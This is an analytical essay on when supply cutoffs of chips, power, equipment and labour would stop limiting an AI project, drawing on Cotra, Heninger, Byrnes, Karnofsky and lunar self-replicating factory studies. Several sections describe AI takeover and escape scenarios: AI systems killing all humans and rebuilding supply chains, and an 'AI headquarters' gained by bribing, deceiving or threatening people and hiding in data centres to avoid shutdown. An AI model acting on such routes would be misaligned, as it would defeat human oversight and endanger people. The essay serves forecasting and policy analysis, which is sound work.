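# Self-sufficiency thresholds: when a supply cutoff would no longer stop an AI project

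## What an AI project needs from outside, and when a cutoff stops mattering

An AI project may be a company, a state programme or a group of AI systems, and it consists of the sites, machines and people it controls. No leading project today makes everything it runs on. Each buys or rents chips, draws electricity through equipment that other firms built, and relies on engineers, electricians and miners it does not employ. Governments and suppliers could therefore try to slow or stop a project with a supply cutoff, which is a deliberate halt to deliveries of chips, energy, equipment, materials or labour.

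Whether a supply cutoff would work depends on what the project still lacks and how long it can go without it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, has described the extreme case, a "self-sufficient AI population" that could keep copying itself even if every human died. A cutoff may matter little long before that point if the project has large stockpiles, a friendly neighbouring state or a goal it can reach soon.

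### One chip, from quartz to data centre

Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles of fused quartz, which has to be extremely pure or it contaminates the melt. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a US Geological Survey summary, counted two companies producing such quartz in the United States in 2025, both around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. The American Ceramic Society describes the deposit there as the purest natural quartz known. Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, India and Russia also produce high-purity quartz, and in 2025 China announced reserves of more than 35 million tons that came close to the Spruce Pine grade in early tests. Goodin lists no economic substitute for most uses. Factories can grow quartz crystals, but these cost about $200 a kilogram, compared with at most $12 for mined quartz. A project under embargo might pay that price even though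 an ordinary buyer would not.

The wafer maker pulls a single large crystal from molten silicon and saws it into thin discs. Japan's Shin-Etsu Chemical leads this industry, ahead of SUMCO and GlobalWafers, according to The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous online book.

A fabrication plant, or fab, turns the disc into chips. It lays down a film of material, adds a light-sensitive coating, projects the circuit pattern onto it, etches away the excess and repeats the cycle for every layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines. According to ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025, Carl Zeiss SMT of Germany is the sole supplier of its lenses and mirrors, and ASML would in effect have to cease business if Zeiss ended the relationship. Exporting EUV machines also requires a government licence, so states can already block supply at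 this stage.

Most of the fabs that matter for AI belong to TSMC of Taiwan. In the second quarter of 2026 it earned 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), while Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%. That share understates TSMC's hold on AI chipmaking, because it includes older and simpler chips. TSMC has the vast majority of advanced 3- and 5-nanometre capacity, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing.

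An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies make this memory: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. TSMC then joins memory and processor on a thin slab of silicon, a step called advanced packaging. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that memory had grown to about two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips by the end of 2025. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, the four leading American designers of these chips, all rely on the same few manufacturers.

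The finished chip goes into a data centre. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Supplying electricity is the slow part of building a data centre. Large transformers take two to four years to arrive, according to Supply Side AI's industry newsletter *The bottleneck is never where the hype says it is*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A developer that wants to match the record must therefore order its transformers long before it knows how large the record will be.

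### Stock and flow

A supply cutoff stops the flow of new chips, fuel, spare parts and hours of work to an AI project. It doesn't remove the project's stock of installed compute, meaning the AI chips it already has running.

OpenAI's growth illustrates the difference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the company had the equivalent of about 400,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later, roughly a fourfold rise. Suppose its total would have kept quadrupling each year, but deliveries stopped on New Year's Day 2026. OpenAI would lose nothing that day, but it would still have 1.7 million at the end of 2026 instead of 6.8 million, and instead of 27 million a year later. The cutoff only prevents growth, so a project that needs only what it already has can ignore it. Delay also works against the outsiders, because a project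 growing at this rate is four times as large for each year they wait to stop deliveries.

The example assumes that the project physically controls its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For a project that rents, even the chips already running are a flow, because the owner can refuse to sell the next hour of use. If the owner is hostile, only chips under the project's own physical control count as a stock.

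How soon a cutoff takes effect also depends on how far up the supply chain outsiders apply it. Cutting the power stops the machines as soon as the backup generators run out of fuel. Withholding finished chips stops the stock from growing once the last deliveries are in place, a step that took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year. Withholding blank wafers would take longer to have an effect, because the fab would still finish the wafers it had already started. ASML says turning a wafer into a finished chip can take up to six months.

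Withholding lithography machines would not reduce the supply of chips at first, since existing machines would keep printing. Output would only stop growing, and only after a long delay. More than a year passes between the delivery of a machine and the sale of chips from a new production line, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

Buyers who expect a cutoff can also build up supplies beforehand. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, before new American export controls effectively closed that market. The timing suggests that the customers were stockpiling.

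Stocks wear out, though, and maintaining them takes a continuing supply of parts and skill. About 95% of the systems that ASML sold in the past thirty years are still in use, but the company has to redesign obsolete electronics and recover knowledge lost when engineers retire to keep its 1990s models running. Maintenance and upgrades brought in a quarter of its revenue in 2025, heise online reports. A fab without that support would keep its machines but probably lose output gradually as one after another drifted out of tolerance.

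### When a cutoff binds

A cutoff is binding if it changes what the project can do within the period that matters. Whether it does depends on three lengths of time: *b*, how long the project can run on its stores and on goods already in the pipeline; *s*, how long it needs to restore the supply or find a substitute; and *t*, the time left until the date the outsiders care about. Any shortage starts at *b* and ends at *s*, so the cutoff can bind only if *b* is shorter than both *s* and *t*.

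Hurricane Helene provided an accidental test in 2024, when it devastated the area around Spruce Pine. Sibelco, one of the two quartz producers there, restarted a little over ten days later, and Tom's Hardware's *Quartz mine crucial for making chips reopens* predicted no trouble for chipmakers. Here *s* was about ten days, which is short compared with the months a wafer spends in a fab. The episode is weak evidence about a deliberate cutoff, which could last for years and cover both producers.

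The effect of a cutoff depends on quantity as well as time, because a buyer who loses one source may be able to outbid other buyers for what remains. In 2024 and 2025 the four American designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced logic wafers, the kind used to make the processor itself. Makers of phones and computers took much of the rest. If half of the world's supply had disappeared, the AI companies could have outbid the phone makers and lost little. They could not have done the same for memory, because by late 2025 the four designers were already taking nearly all of it and the three manufacturers had effectively sold out. Any loss of memory would have meant fewer AI chips.

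These conditions change quickly, so anyone judging a cutoff needs the current quarter's figures. Packaging was the tightest stage in late 2024 but had eased a year later. By the second quarter of 2026, AI demand had helped to fill TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines, so spare capacity for logic wafers had probably shrunk. Forecasters disagree about memory. TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026), from February, forecast that supply and demand would converge, whereas Epoch AI in May expected the shortage to continue through 2027.

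The value of *t* depends on the outsiders' purpose, so a cutoff can work against a project for one purpose and fail for another. If they want to stop a dangerous model from running this week, a chip embargo is useless, and they need to cut its power or end its cloud contract. If they want to keep a project from outgrowing every rival over three years, the embargo is a strong measure, as the OpenAI arithmetic shows. If they fear that the project will find much better training methods within six months, stopping chip deliveries may achieve very little because, as Epoch AI points out, companies can research and train new models on a fixed amount of compute.

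### Whose people are inside

Labour is harder to count than chips. In the published conversation *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree about how many people AI systems will continue to need. Cotra guesses that they need tens of millions today. Lee accepts that figure but doubts that it will fall fast.

For a state programme with loyal citizens, a workforce of tens of millions need not be an obstacle. A large country has its own miners, electricians and truck drivers, so it does not need robots to replace them. It only needs the necessary people to be inside its borders, but a government can command a million workers and still lack the several hundred who know how to keep an EUV machine aligned. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, restarting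 the fabs might take decades, because so much of the knowledge exists only in the heads of people who tend particular machines. ASML has a milder version of this problem, because engineers with the expertise it needs are scarce and it can seldom hire them from other industries.

AI systems acting without any humans would have to replace all of these workers, even the technician who connects fibre-optic cables in a crawl space. They therefore need much more from outside than a company does, even if both use identical chips. Applying the AI-only standard to a staffed company overstates its dependence. Applying the company standard to AI systems acting alone wrongly assumes they have workers to do physical tasks.

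An intermediate case is AI systems with some human helpers, who wear cameras and earpieces and follow instructions step by step. Cotra finds it plausible that thousands of such people could be enough if millions of robots did the rest. Lee disagrees because the remaining jobs are scattered across the world, and a mine in Chile needs someone on site. Lee's view fits present technology better, since Cotra's number assumes robots far more useful than today's. The number of helpers still matters a great deal to a cutoff, because tens of millions of workers are visible and governments can appeal to them to stop, while a project might keep a thousand people through pay, conviction or threats. Cotra expects a few coerced people or willing defectors to become important once the number falls that low.

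### Three routes past dependence, and the order of the tests

In Cotra's account, a project could outgrow its need for outsiders in three ways. AI systems could keep improving AI software, so that the installed chips do more and new ones matter less. Robots could take over the work in mines, fabs and power plants and build more machines. The project could also use its influence to keep supplies coming, by paying, persuading, manipulating or coercing the people who control them. In the terms used above, software lets a project achieve more before a shortage hurts, robots shorten *s*, and influence may prevent the cutoff.

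Someone judging a particular project can take the tests in the following order, since an early answer often makes the later ones unnecessary.

1. Fix what the outsiders want to prevent, and by what date.
2. Establish what the project controls: whether it has loyal staff, and whether it owns its chips or rents them. If it rents, and the owner is willing to act, the owner can switch it off and the supply chain hardly matters.
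3. For each remaining outside supply, estimate *b* and *s*, and look for the shortage that would start first and last past the point where it does harm.
4. Ask whether software, robots or influence would remove that particular shortage in time. Software comes first here, because it needs no deliveries and can start on the day of the cutoff.
5. Ask whether the outsiders would recognise the situation, agree on a response and carry it out while the cutoff could still bind.

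## Three separate thresholds: survival, growth and defence

An AI project can become independent of outside supplies at three thresholds, which it might reach years apart. At the survival threshold, it can keep its existing machines running without outside supplies. At the growth threshold, it can add machines and computing power without those supplies. At the defence threshold, it can keep adding them while outsiders attack it. A project that can build new machines in peacetime may lose them faster than it replaces them once someone starts bombing its power plants.

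### Cotra's definition and forecast

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) wanted a clearer milestone than "artificial general intelligence", which people interpret in very different ways. To meet hers, an AI population must be able to keep copying itself indefinitely with no humans alive. She counts the chips, power plants, robots and industry that sustain the AI systems as part of that population.

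Robots would have to maintain the power supply and the data centres, and replace worn-out parts. The AI systems would also have to multiply, at first perhaps by making their own code more efficient so that more copies fit on the same chips. Cotra expects those gains to run out, after which the population could grow only by mining quartz, making wafers, printing chips and building more power plants. Eventually the population would exhaust its usual materials and need new ones, and it might have to protect itself against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

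The definition depends on what people have built as well as on what AI systems can do. Suppose an AI system could run a power plant through robots, but humans still ran all the power plants. If the humans died, the system might not get enough robots working before the grid failed. Cotra is content with this definition because she expects AI companies, fabs and equipment makers to automate as soon as they can. Her forecast depends heavily on her doubt that regulation, workplace culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the capabilities exist.

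In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not to exist within ten. Lee, who doubts that useful robots will spread so quickly, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. Cotra also expects a period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few humans still working are replaceable.

Cotra's thought experiment removes both the project's own staff, who would still be there after a supply cutoff, and everyone who might attack the project. An AI population could therefore meet the definition and still lose its only chip factory to an air strike if people were alive to order one. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on humans for important physical tasks.

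### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Full self-sufficiency is distant, so forecasters also need intermediate milestones. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) defines these by how much a sector's output would fall if people stopped working in it. In farming, the fall would always have been 100%, because modern machines, though far better than medieval ones, still need farmers to run them.

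She calls the first departure from that pattern *adequacy*. A sector reaches it when machines alone can produce something, however slowly and badly. The next is *parity*, when losing the AI systems would slow the sector more than losing the people would. Humans may still do many important tasks better at that stage. The last is *supremacy*, when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached this stage, since a human partner only makes a strong chess program slower and more expensive to use.

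The losses from removing people and from removing machines don't have to add up to 100%, because each makes the other more productive. Removing farm machinery would probably cut yields by well over 90%, and removing the farmers would cut them by 100%. A company can therefore depend enormously on AI and still be nowhere near adequacy.

Cotra applies the scale to AI research and to AI production, by which she means everything that goes into making and running AI systems, from fabs and their equipment to power plants. In April 2026 she thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy. If AI agents replaced every human researcher, she expected the agents to get stuck and progress to stop within weeks. But she wasn't certain, and she noted that nobody would run the experiment when it might barely succeed. In Planned Obsolescence, the newsletter she edits, she guessed that research would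 reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within a year after that.

AI's contribution to research has grown since then. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company crosses when AI has plausibly made its progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who took no part in METR's investigation of the company, interprets the METR team's report as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by November. If AI doubled the company's speed, removing the AI systems would slow it by about half. Parity would require that removing the researchers slow it by less than that, but the doubling doesn't show whether this is true, because the researchers were there throughout.

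A project's ability to withstand a supply cutoff depends more on production than on research. Cotra reasons that the AI systems produced by automated research would need far less data than present systems to learn new skills, including mining, electrical engineering and chipmaking. The remaining work would mainly be to install AI in enough places and build enough robots and other machinery for it to operate. That would still require a great deal of construction, because production adequacy depends on having physical equipment at every necessary stage, whereas research can speed up inside existing data centres. A project could therefore reach supremacy in research while a chip embargo still prevented it from growing.

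Supremacy in production, at the far end of the scale, would mean that people hindered practically any physical task with a measurable result. Cotra places this well beyond bare self-sufficiency. She expects that by then every country would depend on an automated military, and that AI systems could easily take over if they wanted to.

### Counting the people who are still needed

Another way to weaken the definition is to ask how many humans would have to stay alive for the AI population to keep going. In her conversation with Lee, Cotra called full self-sufficiency a late milestone and expected one of these weaker versions to be more useful for policy. She would like someone to regularly estimate the number of humans needed, which she guesses is in the tens of millions today, and track its fall towards a million, 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000.

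The number of workers a project needs means little unless we also know what they must be able to do, which Cotra and Lee also discuss. A project can easily replace helpers who only follow instructions, but outsiders could do great damage by persuading a few hundred specialised engineers to resign. An assessment should therefore record how many workers the project needs and how long it would take to train a replacement for each.

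### A condition for all three thresholds

A simple calculation connects the three thresholds. Let *b* now be a rate instead of a length of time. It is the number of machines a project builds in a year without outside supplies, as a percentage of those it has. Let *d* be the percentage that fail in a year, and *a* the percentage that attackers destroy or disable. The stock of machines then changes by *b* − *d* − *a* per cent a year.

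A hypothetical project has 100 machines, a replacement rate of 30%, a failure rate of 20% and, in wartime, losses to attack of 15%.

| Threshold | Condition | Invented project |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | *b* is at least *d* | 30 against 20: met |
| Growth | *b* is greater than *d* | 30 against 20: met, and the stock grows 10% a year |
| Defence | *b* is greater than *d* + *a* | 30 against 35: not met, and the stock shrinks 5% a year |

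In a peaceful year the project starts with 100 machines, builds 30, loses 20 and ends with 110. In a year of war it loses another 15 and ends with 95. At the same percentage rates, it would have about 161 machines after five years of peace and 77 after five years of war.

A project that fails the defence condition could still last for years. With its stock shrinking by 5% a year, it would take more than thirteen years to lose half its machines, and it might finish whatever the attackers feared long before then. Attackers who only want to stop its growth would need to cause losses of just 10% a year. They could also target the project's capacity to make replacements. If they destroyed half of that capacity, *b* would fall to 15%, the stock would shrink by 20% a year, and half of it would be gone in about three years.

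The rates should be those that would hold after the cutoff. A cutoff lowers *b*, since the project can no longer build anything that contains an imported part. It may also raise *d*, because machines fail sooner without the maker's spare parts and technicians. Figures from normal operations will therefore make a project look more independent than it is.

Each kind of necessary equipment also needs its own calculation, because an average over all machines could hide one kind that the project can't replace. For example, a project might replace its robots faster than they break but have no way to make chips. Its *b* for chips is then zero, and extra robots won't help unless they can build a fab.

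The condition also shows why adequacy in production is not enough for survival. Suppose a project has a million chips, a fifth of which fail every year, and a fully automated supply chain that makes 10,000 new ones a year. The chain has reached adequacy because machines alone are producing chips. But the project would lose 200,000 chips a year at first, and would shrink until it levelled off at 50,000 chips, a twentieth of its original size, where annual failures would equal production.

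Finally, the survival condition concerns the number of machines, not the number of AI systems running on them. If better software doubled the number of copies each chip could run, a project that built nothing and lost a fifth of its chips would end the year with 60% more copies. While such gains last, they can hide a failure to meet the condition.

### Would an AI that killed everyone survive?

Some writers on AI risk have imagined a superhuman AI that kills every human in the same second. In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger argues that an AI that did this in something like today's world would probably doom itself too.

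Data centres draw electricity from a grid with countless parts that can break, and people run the grid and make the replacement parts. Heninger gives graphics processors, the chips that do most AI work, a lifetime of about five to seven years, or a failure rate of very roughly 14% to 20% a year. Replacing them takes the whole chip supply chain and the engineers whose unwritten knowledge keeps it running. If the AI killed these people, *b* would fall close to zero.

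Heninger grants that a sufficiently intelligent AI might work out how to do everything itself. But it could be confident of this only after trying, and an AI with long-term goals would be foolish to stake its existence on untested skills. Robots with hands as good as ours wouldn't be enough, since most humans have excellent hands and can't make semiconductors. The AI could practise first, but people would notice it running its own fab or power grid much more easily than they would notice it deceiving them about its goals. It could also coerce or persuade the people who have the skills, though Heninger thinks this would be hard because there are so many of them in so many countries.

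The argument depends on the AI caring about the future. Heninger admits that an AI might not, and that some humans have killed others and then themselves. So the essay gives a reason why a prudent AI would wait, but no protection against a reckless or mistaken one. One reader objected that Heninger had missed some obvious partial solutions by not trying to solve the problem from the AI's side.

Steven Byrnes, who writes about AI safety, has described a solution of that kind in a separate online debate. He supposes that all humans are dead and one AI remains, as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann. It runs on a single chip with a solar panel and remotely operates two robots. Each time the robots salvage another chip and panel, the AI can run another copy of itself. The robots can also build more robots from salvaged parts and repair one another. Byrnes says that solar cells can last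 thirty years and that some graphics processors have reportedly lasted for decades. He thinks the AI could find hundreds of millions more processors in houses and data centres. The robots needn't be sophisticated, since students have built a remotely operated one for about $20,000 that can vacuum and cook a meal.

The AI would eventually have to make new chips. Byrnes believes a supply chain designed for simplicity would look very different from today's, which companies designed to minimise cost. For example, an AI could draw circuits with electron beams instead of using EUV machines. Electron-beam equipment is far too slow for commercial production, but Byrnes considers it much easier to build, and an AI with no competitors could fill enormous warehouses with it.

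A commenter answered that the chips, panels and robots all depend on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months of its collapse. The commenter expected power grids to fail within days, leaving the AI without electricity before it could build anything. Without an industrial economy, the commenter thought, an AI might need at least 300 to 3,000 years before it could keep producing robots. Byrnes pointed out that he had included solar panels so that the AI wouldn't need a grid. The commenter, who had missed this, then agreed that an AI with its own solar power could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though slowly and painfully.

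They still disagree about how much computing power the AI needs and how long its equipment lasts. Byrnes assumes that about one chip is enough for a mind of human ability. The commenter expects the first AI systems that capable to need much more, in which case a few chips on a roof could not run even one copy.

Suppose the AI collects 100 million processors. If 20% fail each year, as Heninger's lower figure for their lifetime suggests, only about 1,400 will still work after fifty years. If 5% fail each year, which is closer to what Byrnes expects of carefully tended chips, nearly 8 million will still work, and the AI would have several decades to learn chipmaking by trial and error. Salvaged chips in storage might last longer than either figure implies, which helps Byrnes's case.

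Byrnes has the better argument about whether an AI could ever recover, provided that the AI is as capable as he supposes and has power, chips and working robots from the start. Heninger is more persuasive about the risk, because an AI that hadn't tested its robots on these tasks would have little reason to trust that the plan would work.

We can't learn much about an embargo from either case. Byrnes's AI can take the chips in any data centre because nobody is left to stop it. Under a supply cutoff, other people still own those chips and can defend them.

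### Sites that outsiders cannot shut down

If humans are still alive, the calculation must include *a* again. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how AI systems might keep *a* low. Karnofsky assumes that the systems want to overthrow humanity and can coordinate with one another, and asks whether they could succeed with no more than human ability.

He assumes that training the first human-level system takes about 10³⁰ computing operations and that running it takes about 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. Whoever trained the system could use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's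 working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on the hardware they already had.

Karnofsky recognises that if the danger became obvious while most servers were in a few places, humans could still attack or shut down those places and drastically reduce the AI population. The AI systems would therefore need what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property they controlled where they could safely run servers and factories. They might bribe, deceive or threaten people into buying the land and renting the machines. They might hide inside a company's own data centre while appearing to do their normal work. They could defend territory if they already operated enough military drones, or they could offer their services to a government in return for its protection.

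Several things could then discourage an attack. The headquarters would legally belong to humans, so the authorities might not recognise it, and even if they became suspicious, they might not know how large the threat was. The AI systems could spread over many sites, some underground, and acquire enough weapons and allies to make governments hesitate, as many small countries do today. Karnofsky doesn't think keeping the number of AI systems small would remove the danger, because a single escaped system could rent spare computing power and multiply.

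Karnofsky calls these scenarios speculative and cares less about their details than about the general point that a population of this size would probably find some way to protect itself. That is plausible for a population that remains hidden, but the headquarters in his account buys or rents its hardware. It has a low *a* and may have a *b* of nearly zero. This doesn't matter as long as nobody knows what it is, since suppliers will go on selling to it. Once outsiders identify it, they can stop selling to it without using force. The headquarters is therefore most vulnerable between its discovery and the time when it can make its own chips and power equipment, and the length of that period depends on production. Karnofsky mentions factories but doesn't estimate how long the AI systems would take to build them.

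Karnofsky took 2036 as a fairly early date for the first human-level system. Some experts now expect a greater danger much sooner. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that the head of the Alignment Research Center sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government within a year if nothing slows AI development. Such a system might find ways to defend itself that Karnofsky's population of human-level AIs could not, but it would still need replacement machines.

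### Nuclear deterrence

A state programme's own country may already serve as its protected site. Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) examines whether the country that leads in AI could achieve "complete world domination" through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. Davidson tentatively concluded that it could, if it made a determined effort to stop others from copying its technology.

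Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objected that this overlooked nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet the United States cannot dominate either, because each can threaten terrible damage in return. Before nuclear weapons, a state's power to resist coercion depended heavily on its population and wealth. Now a state with a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still strike back, can resist coercion without matching its rival's economy. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of an interview with the two scholars, argues that even a state with a massive lead in AI cannot fully impose its will on a rival whose second-strike forces survive.

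Davidson agreed that the essay should have addressed deterrence and gave two replies. The first was that if the leading country eventually settled space, Russia and North Korea would hold only a tiny share of all resources, even if nobody ever conquered them. Davidson admitted that this was somewhat different from domination as the essay defined it. The second reply, which Davidson called more speculative, was that a country with such an economic advantage would also gain a huge technological one, and would probably at some point be able to destroy its rivals' ability to retaliate.

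The space argument does not answer Winter-Levy's objection on Earth for now. The argument about technology addresses the central point of the dispute, and Winter-Levy has also written about how AI might threaten deterrence. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warns that a large AI lead could make it possible to disarm an opponent in a first strike, which might begin and end a war within hours. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that existing arsenals protect a state only temporarily, and that a state without comparable AI could not strengthen its forces fast enough. Deterrence survived earlier shocks such as intercontinental missiles and missiles with several warheads, but the Americans and the Soviets both mastered those technologies. That history is less reassuring about a world in which only one side has superhuman AI.

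Nuclear weapons affect a project's defence threshold mainly by lowering *a*. Governments will be reluctant to bomb a data centre that belongs to a nuclear power, even if the project there cannot make any chips. Sabotage and cyberattacks remain possible, as do embargoes. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that deterrence has never ended coercion or intense competition between states. If deterrence prevents all attacks, *a* is zero and the defence condition becomes the same as the growth condition, *b* greater than *d*. Outsiders would then have to rely mainly on withholding supplies. A company that has lost its own government's support does not have this protection, and neither does a group of AI systems hiding in a rented data centre.

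## How to list a project's outside needs and measure what is missing

Outsiders who are unwilling to attack a project have to choose which supplies to withhold, so they need a list of what the project cannot make. An assessor can draw up the list in this order.

1. List the inputs stage by stage. Start with what keeps the installed machines running, such as electricity, cooling, spare parts and technicians. Then add what the project needs in order to install more machines, and what the makers of those machines need in turn.
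2. Mark the inputs that the project makes for itself and could go on making after a cutoff.
3. For every other input, note how long the project's stores would last, what could replace the input and how long the change would take.
4. Find the input whose loss would hurt most, judging by how much output the project would lose and for how long.

Take a hypothetical company that owns a data centre and burns gas to power it.

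| Input | Source | Stores last | Replacement takes | Result of a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Its own turbines | – | – | None while gas and turbine parts last |
| Gas | A pipeline | 10 days | 18 months | Everything stops from day 10 to month 18 |
| Turbine parts | One foreign maker | 1 year | 3 years | Power declines from year 1 to year 3 |
| AI chips | One foreign maker | No spares | 8 years | No growth for 8 years, and slow shrinkage |
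| Pump parts | Several foreign makers | 2 years | 1 year | None |

Cutting off gas would stop this company within a month, and withholding chips would stop it from growing. Withholding pump parts would have no effect, because the company would find another source a year before its stores ran out. Its electricity supply looks safe if the assessor's list leaves out gas and turbine parts. Every input that a project makes has inputs of its own, so the assessor has to return to the first step after finishing the second.

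The list can become very long. The blogger dnhkng writes in *The Silicon Leash* that ASML alone has more than 5,000 suppliers. National input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, can provide a first draft, but they group together products that cannot replace one another. An assessor can reasonably stop tracing a supply chain when it reaches goods that the project's own territory produces in quantity, or goods with too many independent sellers for an embargo to cover them all.

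### Closure and the self-copying lunar factory

Engineers met the same problem when they tried to design machines that build copies of themselves. They use the word *closure* for the share of its own inputs that such a system can make. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), from a 1980 NASA summer study, illustrates how much depends on what the system starts with. In its example, all but one of a row of industrial robots lack only a fuse. The complete robot takes a fuse from a conveyor belt and plugs it into its neighbour, which starts to work. In a sense the robot has reproduced, but somebody else did nearly all the work by building the neighbour. A company that installs purchased chips in purchased racks is in much the same position.

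The NASA team wanted to land a 100-tonne "seed" on the Moon that would turn lunar soil into another 100 tonnes of its own components every year. To do this without help, the factory would have to process all the materials it contained (matter closure), generate enough energy in the right form (energy closure) and direct every operation (information closure). The designers also had to ask whether it could make every item, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. A university laboratory that etches a few dozen chips a month can't make enough of them, or make them fast enough, to supply a data centre.

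The team's method was to check, one function at a time, whether the factory could assemble all its machines, make all their parts, extract the materials for the parts, mine the minerals for the materials, and transport, inspect, store and repair everything. Wherever it couldn't, the designers would add a machine and start again, since the new machine might need parts that the factory couldn't make either. This process ends only if each part requires, on average, fewer than one new part to produce it. A design that starts with 100 parts and needs half a new part for each will end with 200. If it needs 0.9 of a new part for each, it will end with 1,000, and if it needs one or more, the number of parts will grow without limit.

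The list can end for a large enough system, because the world's factories, together with the people in them, make more factories. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, quotes this argument about the factories of the United States. NASA's team could not say how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be, which is the number that would be most useful to an embargoed project.

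Freitas and Merkle also describe Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which a century ago took in ore, coal and rubber from the company's own mines and plantations and made nearly every part of a car. But a factory can make every part of a car without being able to make its own presses and lathes. *Are self replicating machines feasible* uses a stricter standard, which requires a system to also make all the tools it uses to make its components. By that standard, a chip company that makes all its own chips on imported machines still has a large gap in what it can produce for itself.

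### The expensive last tenth

The NASA team calculated closure only for chemical elements. It began with the mass of soil the factory must process to get enough of one element for a kilogram of product. This *extraction ratio* is the element's share of the product divided by (its share of the soil × the fraction of it that the process recovers). If an element makes up 1% of the product and 0.1% of the soil, and the process recovers 93% of it, the ratio is 0.01 ÷ (0.001 × 0.93), or about 11. A factory that processes 5 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product would get less than half of the element it needs.

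For a whole factory, the scarcest element determines how much soil must be processed for each kilogram built. A factory with the same mix of 84 elements as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms. The team's own design used only 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms. For both mixes, and for a third that the team tried, between 2 and 14 kilograms were enough for more than 90% closure, so most of the soil was needed for the last tenth.

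Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on the design, concluded that it might be cheaper to settle for 90–95% closure and import the rest from Earth. Engineers call such imports "vitamin parts", after the nutrients an animal has to eat because it can't make them. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had similarly estimated 90–96% closure, with the remainder consisting of light items that are hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. At 96%, a lunar base would need only a twenty-fifth as much material from Earth. This is good advice for a factory with a friendly supplier, but a project that expects an embargo would have to spend heavily on making the last few per cent itself or redesign its machines to avoid needing them.

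Microchips usually come first on the list of imports because the equipment that makes them is so much heavier than the chips. Freitas and Merkle put the ratio at roughly 35,000 to 1. The NASA design nevertheless included a chip plant of 7 tonnes. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016) write in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* that this earlier strategy did not attempt full closure, but Freitas and Merkle say the team aimed for 100% closure in materials, parts and energy. Freitas co-edited the NASA report, and the chip plant supports this account of the aim. However, the team never proved that the factory could make all its parts. According to the appendix *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, the seed would have contained about a million parts, and a complete inventory of even a simple system would probably have taken tens of thousands of hours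 of work.

### Why 95% closure can mean full dependence

Metzger and colleagues propose to start with less and let the industry develop. Their first load weighs 7.7 tonnes and includes excavators, chemical plants, 3D printers and three humanoid robots controlled remotely from Earth. These machines build a cruder second generation, which builds a better third, and so on through six generations. At first all the electronics come from Earth. The third generation makes 90% of its own by mounting imported chips on local circuit boards, and the share rises to 95%, 99% and finally 100%. The plan needs 41 tonnes from Earth in total, or only 12 if the industry grows more slowly at first.

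A closure figure can be very misleading. In the masses listed for the first load, electronics account for about 390 kilograms of the 7.7 tonnes, or 5%. A lunar industry that could make everything except electronics would therefore have 95% closure by mass, but without imports it could not build a working excavator.

Growth makes the problem worse. Metzger and colleagues also ran their model without local chipmaking, and the mass of imported chips grew exponentially along with the industry. Suppose the NASA factory started at 100 tonnes, doubled its mass every year and had to import 5% of the added mass as electronics. It would need 5 tonnes of electronics in the first year, 10 in the second and more than 2,500 in the tenth. If imports were cut off at the start, a 50-tonne stockpile would run out in the fourth year, when the factory had reached 1,100 tonnes. Doubling the stockpile would add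 less than a year.

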